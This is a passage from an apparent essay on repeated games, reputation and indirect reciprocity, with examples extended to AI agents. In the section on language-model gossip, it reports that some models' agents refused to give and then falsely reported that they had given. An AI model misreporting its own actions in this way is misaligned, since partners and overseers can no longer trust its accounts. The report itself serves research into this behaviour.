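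Small private shocks remove that indifference:

1. When a competitor enters, the shop knows that the next competitor will not see anything older than the current round. Earlier events affect neither the shop's payoffs nor anyone's later reaction. Since a shock almost always leaves the shop with one strictly best action, its choice cannot depend on those events.
2. The competitor therefore expects the same response whether the previous round ended in a fight or in accommodation. It too has one strictly best action, so it ignores the previous round.
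3. The shop now gains nothing from fighting, because no later competitor will react to it. If the shocks are small, it always accommodates, and every competitor enters.

The general proof extends this reasoning to longer memories. A player with a strict preference will react to a payoff-irrelevant event only if someone else will react to it later, and that later player needs the same kind of reason. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012), an earlier version of the work, shows that if one player's best reply uses more than K rounds of the past, some other player's strategy must use more than K + 1. Unless at least two players have unlimited memory, some player is the last who could react to the event and so has no reason to.

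Players who take turns can still cooperate under this theorem. Suppose that the two players in the running example alternate in choosing their actions. The partner's last action is still in force, so it affects today's payoffs and is part of the state. A state-only player may therefore respond to it. With δ = 0.8, it is an equilibrium for each player to cooperate when the partner's standing action is cooperation, and to return to cooperation with a probability of about 0.36 when it is defection. Under these strategies, continuing to cooperate brings 30, and switching to defection brings about 28. The return has to be random because a patient player would return to cooperation at once if its partner never did, and would wait if its partner always did. Bhaskar and colleagues confirm that private shocks do not eliminate cooperative equilibria of this type.

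However, the theorem does not cover games with simultaneous moves, such as the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a rule that cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and otherwise defects needs only one round of memory. As with grim trigger, both players strictly prefer to follow the rule after every outcome, and a shock of a point or two does not change that. Each player has a reason to react to the past because the other is reacting to it at the same time, so neither depends on a later player. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) gives a similar example with a simultaneous version of the shop game. It also cites a folk theorem by Mailath and Olszewski for strategies with limited memory. The robustness argument therefore does not apply to the game where state-only play lowers the players' payoffs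 most.

The result also requires that what players see in each round reflects only the latest action. The same working paper describes a case where this condition fails. People in a line each decide whether to support the person before them, and hope for support from the person after. Everyone prefers universal support to none, but would most like to receive it without giving it. Each sees only how many of the last two people gave support, and gives it only if both did. Someone who sees that only one gave cannot tell which of the two refused. If she thinks it was the more recent one, her support would achieve nothing, because the next person would also see only one and refuse. She therefore refuses too, which makes the threat that keeps everyone giving credible. If she had known that the earlier person refused and the later one gave, she would have wanted to give, and the threat would not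 have been credible, so in this case people who know less about the past can sustain more cooperation.

Finally, the shocks are new in every round. If a player's private inclination persists across rounds, past behaviour helps to predict future behaviour, so even a player who cares only about the future has a reason to consider history.

### Bygones and renegotiation

Maskin and Tirole's principle that bygones are bygones has support from Harsanyi and Selten, who called a closely related condition "an indispensable requirement" for a rational theory of equilibrium selection. The principle is also intuitively appealing because punishment is wasteful. If two players using grim trigger can talk, they have good reason to resume cooperating after a defection. But a player who expects to be forgiven has no reason to fear punishment, so the threat no longer sustains cooperation.

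Farrell and Maskin turned this objection into a formal test, as did Bernheim and Ray (1989) in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which all players would rather switch to the play it prescribes after a different history. Grim trigger fails because both players prefer the continuation worth 30 to the one worth 17. The milder rule with a single round of mutual defection also fails, because at the start of the punishment each player expects an average of 27.4 and both would rather skip it.

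These punishments fail because they also hurt the injured player. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) showed that cooperation can survive if the offender makes amends instead. Both players cooperate until one defects. The offender must then cooperate for one round while the injured player defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender refuses, the same requirement applies in the next round.

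In the running example with δ = 0.8, an offender about to make amends expects an average of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 30 = 24. The injured player expects 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 30 = 31.4, which is more than the 30 it would get by forgiving the offence, so it has no reason to renegotiate. No other way of playing the game would give both players more. The offender makes amends because refusing would earn it 17 in that round and leave it still owing amends, for an average of 22.6. Neither player has a reason to offend in the first place, since defecting and then making amends averages 26.6, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

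This requires more patience than grim trigger. The offender gives up 17 points now to get 30 instead of 0 in the next round, so δ must be at least 17/30, or about 0.57, compared with 0.35 for grim trigger. If players are patient enough, the prospect of renegotiation is a reason to use punishments that compensate the injured player, not a reason to ignore history.

Renegotiation also threatens the state-only equilibrium, since players who can agree to abandon a punishment can presumably agree to abandon permanent defection too. Permanent defection passes the weak test because play continues the same way after every history, so the players have nothing better to switch to within that equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones. Permanent defection fails this test because two players earning 17 points each would both gain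 by moving to van Damme's arrangement.

This leaves only the principle that players should treat identical situations identically, which can make them worse off even when nobody has done anything wrong. Imagine two cyclists who meet every morning on a narrow path. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. With no prior agreement, each picks a side at random on the first morning, and both happen to keep left. It would be sensible for them to keep left again the next day. But the path is the same as it would have been if both had kept right, so the principle requires them to act as they would have in that case. They could have agreed on a side in advance, but they can't use the first morning's result to choose one.

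### How reinforcement learning came to use state-only policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, comes from the theory of decisions by a single agent. The agent observes a state and chooses an action, and these determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state.

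Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a corridor with three cells, L, M and R. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R brings a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of being in M, when the agent heads right, satisfies

V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M),

which gives about 0.98. The equation contains nothing about how the agent reached M or how often it slipped on the way. The same holds in every finite problem of this kind: each state has a single best attainable value, and an agent that always takes an action with the highest value attains it. Remembering more cannot improve on this.

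If the agent cannot see the current state, the past is useful only as evidence about it. Suppose a sensor that is right 85% of the time reports which of two rooms contains an object. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The agent can then discard the reports and keep only the probability.

A stochastic game extends the single-agent model to several agents, each with its own reward. Researchers carried over policies that depend only on the state, and with them the habit of treating other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this treatment is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but fails when they are learning too. Memory is valuable here because it affects what others choose to do. For example, a partner may well behave better towards an agent that remembers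 defections. A single-agent model can't represent this effect because its environment, such as a slippery corridor, doesn't respond to what the agent remembers.

How much agents lose by conditioning only on the current state depends on how their interests relate. When all of them receive the same reward, some state-only joint policy achieves the highest possible total, although agents that choose separately may fail to settle on the same one. Shapley showed that state-only strategies are enough for optimal play in two-player zero-sum games. Agents do lose when their interests partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where patient learners need one bit of memory, recording whether anyone has defected, to sustain cooperation.

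Garrido-Merchán warns experimenters that a reported rate of cooperation reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. With his payoffs, an experiment that finds defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 may only have measured grim trigger's threshold of 0.5. Likewise, a test that pits a learner with memory against one without it compares the strategies each can express, and provides little evidence about which learns better.

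## The case for conditioning on reputation

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat work only if the injured player meets the offender again. Repeat meetings are rare in a large online market, or among software agents that hire one another for single tasks. An agent there may remember every partner it has had and still know nothing about the next one. The third position is that the agent should then consult a record of how its partner treated others. Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for cases where one agent helps another because the other has helped third parties.

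The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version with c = 1 and b = 5, where no pair meets twice and agents alternate between the two roles. If only the recipient sees what the donor did, no later partner can react, and refusing is the only equilibrium. If everyone sees every action, the agents can all stop giving after the first refusal. In that case, a donor that gives expects −1 now, 5 next round, −1 the round after and so on, while one that refuses expects 0. Giving is at least as good as refusing if the discount factor is at least c/b, or 0.2.

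A public record can therefore replace repeated meetings between the same agents, even if they are fairly impatient. But in a large population, some agent will always be refusing to cooperate, by mistake if not on purpose, so cooperation would not last long under a rule that ends it for everyone after one refusal. The agents need to punish only the offender, which requires a rule for deciding who has offended.

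### Judging a refusal

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) proposed the simplest rule, in which an agent's score rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and donors give to recipients with a high enough score. Under later rules, a donor's reputation also depends on whom it gave to or refused. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares four rules that sort donors into good and bad.

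| Rule | Gave to a good agent | Refused a good agent | Gave to a bad agent | Refused a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The last column matters most. Suppose Bo has refused a good agent, so everyone considers him bad. Ada meets Bo and refuses him, and then Cal meets Ada. Under image scoring, Cal sees only that Ada refused someone, so he refuses her. Ada loses 5, and Cal now has a refusal on his own record. Ada could have avoided this by giving up 1 to help Bo. If every donor reasons this way, they keep giving to Bo and he loses nothing by his bad conduct. Simple standing and stern judging solve the problem by treating Ada's refusal as justified.

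Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How Should We Define Goodness?*, searched systematically through reputation rules, including rules that depend on the donor's own standing. They found eight that keep a high level of cooperation stable, and under all eight a good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation. The eight include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning.

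Zhu and colleagues' proof that truthful gossip can sustain cooperation uses a strategy in which recipients report whether the donor gave, and donors refuse anyone ever reported for refusing. But a donor that refuses a reported agent will itself be reported and lose all future help, so it does better to give, even though giving lowers its payoff by 1. The strategy is therefore not subgame-perfect as written. Reporting only refusals of agents in good standing could repair it if agents are patient.

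Standing rules need more information, however. To judge Ada, Cal has to know Bo's standing at the time, which depends on the standing of the agent Bo refused, and so on. *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) argues that image scoring gives agents no robust incentive to follow it, and that standing rules are not robust to gaps in what agents know.

### What a record must hold

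Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that the threat of contagion can sustain cooperation even without records. An agent that suffers a defection defects against its later partners, they do the same, and eventually the whole community stops cooperating, so agents have a reason not to defect first. The paper also shows that cooperation can be sustained when each agent carries a simple label that changes with both players' actions and labels, and partners need to see nothing else. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies populations that agents keep entering and leaving. It finds that if a record can reflect what both players did in a match, an equilibrium can support any action that gives each agent strictly more than the minimax payoff when everyone takes it.

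Records that show only an agent's own actions are easier to keep. *Community Enforcement When Players Observe Partners' Past Play* (Takahashi, 2010) shows that they can support cooperation if agents are always exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and so are willing to favour partners with a good record. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) adds a small share of committed agents, who follow fixed rules whatever their interests. Such agents are realistic in a large population, and their presence undermines both contagion and Takahashi's construction. It also means that an agent that has often defected is more likely to defect again, so its record helps predict its behaviour.

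Whether cooperation survives then depends on how much an agent gains by defecting against different partners. In the running example, defecting gains 7 points against a partner that cooperates and 17 against one that defects. A defection on the record also loses the agent points later, because others treat it worse. This loss is the same in both cases, since the record doesn't show whom the agent was facing. If the loss is between 7 and 17 points, the agent will cooperate with likely cooperators and defect against likely defectors, as a reputation system requires.

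In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Any penalty for defection large enough to protect cooperators therefore also deters agents from punishing defectors. Heller and Mohlin prove that if agents in such games react only to what they observe about their partner, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, however many past actions they see. Without that restriction, full cooperation is still impossible. The donation game is the boundary case, where the two gains are equal because refusing saves the donor c whatever the recipient is like, so image scoring never gives a donor a strict reason to discriminate.

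In games like the running example, cooperation survives when each agent sees at least two of its partner's past actions, drawn at random from the partner's whole history. Agents cooperate if the sample contains no defections and defect if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, some agents cooperate and some defect.

Showing more of each past round does not always help. Suppose observers learn only whether both players cooperated, as when two traders blame each other and nobody can check. A defector in Garrido-Merchán's game gains 2 and loses 3 for each later defection it provokes, so deterrence requires each defection to provoke at least two-thirds of another on average. But a defection gives both players a bad record, including the victim. Together they provoke more than one new defection, so defection spreads. In the running example, deterrence requires a defection to provoke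 only 7/30 of another, so defection dies out.

The most effective record in the analysis shows an agent's actions only from rounds in which its partner cooperated. Ada's refusal to cooperate with Bo would not count against her if Bo also defected in that round. The table gives the conditions for full cooperation when agents sample at least two past rounds.

| What observers see of each round | Condition for cooperation | Running example | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
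|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own action | Defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector | Yes (7 < 17) | No (2 > 1) |
| Whether both cooperated | Exploiting a cooperator gains less than half of what the cooperator loses | Yes (7 < 15) | No (2 > 1.5) |
| Both players' actions | The same | Yes | No |
| The agent's own action, if its partner cooperated | None | Yes | Yes |

In these equilibria, agents are indifferent after seeing one defection. In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, Clark and colleagues look for strict incentives instead, using records that depend only on an agent's own conduct. An agent stays in good standing until its defections reach a limit. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other, and everyone defects in all other meetings. Justified defections also count, so agents gradually reach the limit, while newcomers arrive with clean records.

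For long-lived agents that rarely make mistakes, this works only if the share of agents in good standing falls within a certain range. If the share is too low, a good record brings too few cooperative partners to be worth protecting. If it is too high, a good record is so valuable that an agent near the limit would let a defector exploit it rather than add to its own count. In the running example, the range is 7/13 to 17/30, or about 54% to 57%. Two agents in good standing then meet in less than a third of rounds, so simple records support some cooperation among strangers but capture less than a third of the possible gain from it. The average payoff is about 21 points, compared with 30 for a pair of grim triggers, and with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs no share works.

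### Reputation as a belief about type

All of these systems can work even if everyone knows that nearly all agents are alike. Ada's standing matters because others have settled on reacting to it. Economists also use "reputation" to mean a belief about what kind of player someone is. Such a belief matters to a partner even if nobody else reacts to it. Maskin and Tirole's state-only players may use reputation in this second sense.

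Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) introduced uncertainty about what kind of partner a player faces into the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin built on this work in their argument about a partner who may be "crazy". In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) showed how much a patient player can gain from such uncertainty when facing a series of short-lived opponents.

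Suppose now that every competitor sees all the shop's past fights, and the first one thinks there is a 1% chance that the shop is committed to fighting every entrant. A competitor enters only if it puts the chance of a fight at one half or less. If the shop then fights, the probability that it is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. After six fights that probability is at least 64%, so nobody enters again. A shop that always fights loses 1 in at most six rounds and earns 1 in all the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99, its average payoff is at least 0.88, so no equilibrium can give the shop less, a guarantee the folk theorem does not provide. If competitors ignored the past, the shop would earn 0.

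Reputations of this kind can fade. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies players whose actions others observe with noise. Once competitors are almost sure that the shop is committed, it can occasionally accommodate an entrant, and they will attribute the evidence to noise. An uncommitted shop will take advantage of this, so its record will drift away from the one a committed shop would produce, and competitors will eventually learn that it is not committed. A patient player may still profit from its reputation for a long time before that happens.

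### Disagreement about who is good

Standing rules assume that agents agree on who is good, but agents that watch different events or misremember them will disagree. Suppose Ada refuses to cooperate with Bo because he is bad, but Cal wrongly thinks Bo is good. Cal will hold Ada's refusal against her and refuse to cooperate with her. Others may then condemn Cal for that, and the disagreement grows. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma.

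Pires and Santos model a population of 100 in which each member always gives, never gives, or gives only to those it considers good. Members tend to copy whichever strategy does better, and 1% of actions and judgements go wrong. When everyone judges privately, giving almost disappears under simple standing, shunning and stern judging. Image scoring does best because it ignores the recipient's standing, which leaves members less to disagree about, but cooperation still stays below 65%. Ignoring the recipient's standing makes image scoring unfair to Ada, but also protects it from the punishment dilemma.

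They then add an artificial agent that always gives to those it considers good and refuses the rest. Based on research about how people judge machines, they assume that people judge this agent by its actions alone. Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation rises considerably even if only a small share of meetings are with the agent. The other two rules require a larger share, but cooperation then jumps to include almost everyone. An artificial agent that gives to everybody lowers cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, so the benefit comes from giving selectively. Greater agreement about who is good doesn't explain the benefit either, because under shunning, disagreement rises along with cooperation, since most members had previously agreed that nearly everyone was bad.

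The result comes from a model without human participants, and two of its features call for caution. Most of the population ends up giving unconditionally and leaves punishment to the artificial agents, so the model predicts that everyone would go back to refusing if those agents were removed. The artificial agents also share a single opinion of everyone, including any errors in it. This is plausible for copies of one system with a common database, but a single misjudgement would turn all the copies against an agent at once.

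### Gossip among language models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can build a usable record by talking. In their donation game, nine agents played 36 pairings. Each agent was the donor four times, and no pair met twice. After each pairing, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors could read the whole log. The prompt told the agents to maximise their own discounted payoff, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers ran each condition five times with each of eight models, none newer than 2025. The table shows the percentage of pairings in which the donor gave.

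| Model | No messages | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | One-bit signals with agreed meaning | Gossip and donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 81 | 15 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 56 | 22 |
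| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 47 | 71 |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The first two models also behaved much as theory recommends. They stopped giving when the prompt included a known last round, and when the discount factor was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2. GPT-4o Mini gave in every round even at 0.1, so incentives cannot explain its high score.

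Part of the effect came from the prompts. Agents read that the log was permanent and that later agents might act on it, and in the main runs they also received advice on how to reason about equilibria. Without the advice, Kimi-K2 fell from 73% to 46% and Gemini rose from 60% to 91%. The "infinite" game also ended after 36 pairings, and differed from the finite one only in what the agents believed.

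Zhu and colleagues conclude that one-bit signals cannot fully replace open-ended messages. The evidence is weak, because Qwen's 69% has a standard error of 24 points over five runs, and four models did as well or slightly better with the signals. Agreement on what the signals mean had a much clearer effect. Without it, o4-mini gave only 20% of the time. This fits Kandori's result that a simple label can be enough.

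With most models, the agents did better than two colluding defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else. But when donors could also report on themselves, Llama, Kimi and Qwen agents often refused to give and then claimed they had, and cooperation with these models fell to 22% or less.

### New names, copies and updates

In that experiment, each agent kept the same name and model throughout. Outside the laboratory, an operator can rename an agent, copy it, wipe its memory or replace its model, and the record may then describe something that no longer exists.

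Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when people on the internet can change their names. In their model, strangers play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Newcomers replace a fixed share of players after each round. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player can defect and return as a newcomer with a clean record.

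Cooperation survives if newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes exploit them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, and established players exploit newcomers with probability q. Defecting gains 1 now. With probability 0.9, the defector stays in the game and returns under a new name. It then has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established player, who exploits it with probability q, leaving it with −1 instead of 1. Otherwise it meets another newcomer and gets 1, whereas an established player would have had a probability q of getting 2. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9q, so q has to be at least about 0.58 to deter defection.

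Requiring newcomers to accept an initial loss lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95, or to 0.89 if a fifth of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium gives a noticeably higher average payoff in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Most cooperation therefore survives free renaming, but the loss falls on newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. The proof applies only when players stay for more than about three rounds on average. The model doesn't cover an operator who creates an agent for one task and then deletes it, because the agent never recovers its initial loss.

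An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee large enough to deter rich players shuts out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one permanent pseudonym per community, and describe an encryption method that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This is harder to apply to AI agents than to people, because an operator can run a thousand copies of one agent, and it isn't obvious whether the copies should share one pseudonym or each have their own.

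Whose record others should consult depends on what the record is for. A record meant to deter misconduct should follow whoever decides how the agent behaves and bears the loss when others refuse to deal with it. That will often be the operator, whose record survives the agent's renaming, copying and updates. A record meant to predict conduct should follow the particular model and its instructions, since two agents of one operator may behave differently. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session, that give access to information about the underlying system. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one plane and also lead to information about others of its type. Such a scheme could serve both purposes if it also named the operator.

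Partners can still react to an agent's record after its memory is wiped, because the record is held elsewhere. Unannounced updates are a bigger problem, because they can make the record a poor guide to how the agent will behave. If each update has a 5% chance of changing how an agent treats its partners, the chance that none of ten updates does so is only about 60%. Partners could give less weight to entries from before an update, but only if they know when it took place.

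Still, some uncertainty about replacement can sustain a reputation. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a player who may at any time be replaced, unseen by others, by a successor of a different type. Opponents therefore never become certain of the player's type, so they never finish the slow learning that erodes reputations in Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's model. If replacements are rare and the player is patient enough, it has a reason to maintain its reputation after any history.

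## The case for conditioning on motives

Suppose a partner defects in the fifth round, leaving the player with 0. The partner may have meant to cooperate and slipped, may have been punishing the player for defecting in the fourth round, or may have wanted 37 points instead of 30. Tit-for-tat defects in the next round in all three cases. The fourth position is that the replies should differ, because past acts matter only as evidence of what a partner wants and how it will behave. The player should overlook an accident, return to cooperating after a punishment, and stop cooperating only in response to exploitation. Standing rules distinguish punishment from exploitation, but they treat an accidental defection as deliberate.

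Maskin and Tirole accept that state-only players may reason this way too. But inference about motives can sustain cooperation only if there is some real doubt about who is selfish, whereas grim trigger can sustain it without such doubt. If two players already know that each cares only about its own points, a defection is no new evidence about motives. An agent that reacts only to such evidence then has no reason to react, so its partner can defect safely.

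### One defection, three conclusions

Bayes' rule shows how much a defection should change an agent's mind. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator, who means to cooperate with those who cooperate, or an exploiter, who always means to defect. Each does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time. If the partner defects in the first round, the probability that it is a reciprocator becomes

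(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05.

Now suppose the same defection comes after three rounds of mutual cooperation. A reciprocator cooperates with probability 0.95 and an exploiter with probability 0.05, so each cooperative round multiplies the odds in favour of a reciprocator by 19. After three rounds the odds are 6,859 to 1. The defection divides them by 19, leaving 361 to 1, so the agent should still be 99.7% sure that it faces a reciprocator.

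In the third case, the agent defected in the previous round. A reciprocator would intend to defect in return, so a defection has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses and should not change the agent's belief.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent on this principle. Their main simulations contain three types of player. A Selfish player values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player values everyone's payoff as much as its own. The third type, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. With R for a player's payoff and B for player i's belief that player j shares its type, its utility is

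Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ.

Suppose the agent can pay 1 to give someone 3. Giving is worth 3B − 1 to the agent, so it gives if B is above one third. It starts with B = 0.5 and therefore gives to strangers. As B rises, it will pay more to give the same amount, up to 2.85 to give 3 when B is 0.95. After each action it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that the other player acted by mistake.

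To interpret another player's refusal to cooperate, an agent has to know what that player believed about the agent. If Alice keeps her money after Bob kept his, she may be selfish, or she may have concluded that Bob is. But Alice's beliefs depend on what she thinks Bob believes, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stop this regress by having each player assume that the other has drawn the conclusions an outsider would draw from the events both players saw.

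If Alice gives even though Bob kept his money, Bob concludes that she is probably Altruistic. He then thinks she is less likely to be a Bayesian Reciprocator, so he values her payoff less. Once he is sure that she gives unconditionally, he stops giving to her. An agent like Bob protects itself well from exploiters but will exploit the unconditionally generous, which a designer may not want.

The simulations used a population of ten. From time to time, one member copied another, favouring those with higher payoffs, or occasionally switched to a random type. The number of options and their costs and benefits varied from one decision to the next, so a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat could not be applied. With errors in 2.5% of actions, Selfish players did best when pairs met fewer than three times, and Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. In games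 of nine rounds, Bayesian Reciprocators stayed ahead of Selfish players at error rates of up to about 30%.

The same agent also sustained cooperation when no pair met twice, if bystanders saw enough of the interactions. It tolerated more than 20% of actions going wrong but was much more sensitive to errors of perception. Once observers misread 7.5% of what they saw, Selfish players took over, because players who had seen different things wrongly assumed that they agreed. Modelling other minds does not remove this version of the punishment dilemma.

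In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added tit-for-tat, always-defect and several other fixed strategies to a population of 100. Cooperation among the fixed strategies collapsed when errors exceeded 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at error rates two to three times as high. It needed no retuning between games with simultaneous moves and games with alternating moves, although the best fixed strategy differed between them.

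These results show what the agent can do when its prior covers exactly the types of player it meets, as it did in each tournament. The Selfish players also considered only the current decision. A patient selfish player would have cooperated for as long as that benefited it, and would have been harder for the agent to identify.

### What people do when they can see intentions

In most experiments, people have to guess whether a defection was deliberate. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, told some subjects. Their subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, and the computer reversed one choice in eight. In the main treatment, subjects saw both what their partner had chosen and what the computer had carried out. In the comparison treatments, they saw only the action carried out, or the computer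 made no errors. Cooperating took 2 points from the subject and gave the partner either 3 or 8. The table shows how often subjects cooperated in the last four games of a session.

| Benefit to partner | Errors, choices hidden | Errors, choices visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Errors no longer reduced cooperation when subjects could see each other's intended choices, as theory predicts. When the benefit is 3 points and choices are hidden, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. If choices are visible, players can use a grim trigger that responds only to deliberate defections, so errors never set it off. The hidden-choice data came from earlier sessions that matched subjects differently, but a much larger body of experiments suggests that the matching procedure doesn't affect cooperation.

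When a partner's choice and the action carried out differed, subjects followed the choice in 82% of cases. Rand and colleagues also estimated that 77% of subjects with the small benefit and 69% with the large one used strategies that ignored the actions carried out. These figures include people who always cooperated or always defected. Strategies that responded only to intentions account for slightly more than half of the subjects in both cases.

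A minority also used outcomes. With the small benefit, about 15% used a strategy that counted both accidental and deliberate defections against the partner. With the large benefit, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. Subjects did not rely less on outcomes as they gained experience.

People also needed less history when they could see intentions. Many waited for two or three defections before responding when choices were hidden, but when choices were visible, most used simple strategies based on at most the previous round, as they did when there were no errors. Rand and colleagues infer that subjects in the hidden treatment used much of their longer memory to work out what their partners meant. This partly supports the view that people use the past as evidence. Subjects could see whether a defection was deliberate but not why the partner had chosen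 it, so the experiment distinguishes accidental from deliberate defections but not punishment from exploitation.

### Judging by results

An agent often can't see what its partner did, let alone what it intended. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose that it should then look only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold T, and defects while the average is below. The threshold lies between the average reward from mutual cooperation and the average reward from cooperating with a defector:

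T = (1 − α) × (reward from mutual cooperation) + α × (reward when exploited).

α sets how lenient the agent is. In the running example, the two rewards are 30 and 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 27. If the partner defects in the fifth round after four rounds of cooperation, the agent's average falls to 24 and it starts to defect. If the partner then cooperates for two rounds while the agent defects, the agent collects 37 twice, its average rises to 27.7, and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare making amends in this way to giving flowers to apologise. It has the same effect as the amends in van Damme's arrangement, but nobody has to identify an offender. After twenty rounds of cooperation, one defection lowers the average only to 28.6, so the agent keeps cooperating.

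They prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward from mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below T, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that for any pair of policies, long-run average rewards do not depend on where the game starts. A game with an absorbing state can violate this assumption, because one early accident may fix the rewards permanently.

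The guarantees don't prevent a partner from taking slightly less than the threshold allows. With T = 27, a partner could defect in just under one round in ten and average almost 30.7, while the agent averaged just over 27 and kept cooperating. A smaller α narrows this margin but makes the agent more likely to punish a partner for bad luck.

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the rule in a fishing game between two agents on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish appear on one side, swim across and mature. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so each agent should leave the young fish for the other, but neither can see whether the other does. The researchers trained one set of neural networks to maximise their own reward and another to maximise the joint reward, and the threshold agent switched between the resulting selfish and cooperative policies. It cooperated with cooperators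 and soon stopped defectors from exploiting it fully.

The next experiment used a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent, so the best joint result comes from never scoring. The agents can see the full state of the game. The rival program, amTFT, estimates how much a partner stands to gain from each uncooperative move, keeps a running total and punishes once the total is too high. In a second, "risky" version, scoring takes 20 points from the opponent with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, so the expected loss is still 2.

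| Measure | Threshold rule | amTFT | Threshold rule, risky | amTFT, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Payoff against a defector, minus what a defector would get | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| What a partner gains by cooperating with it instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

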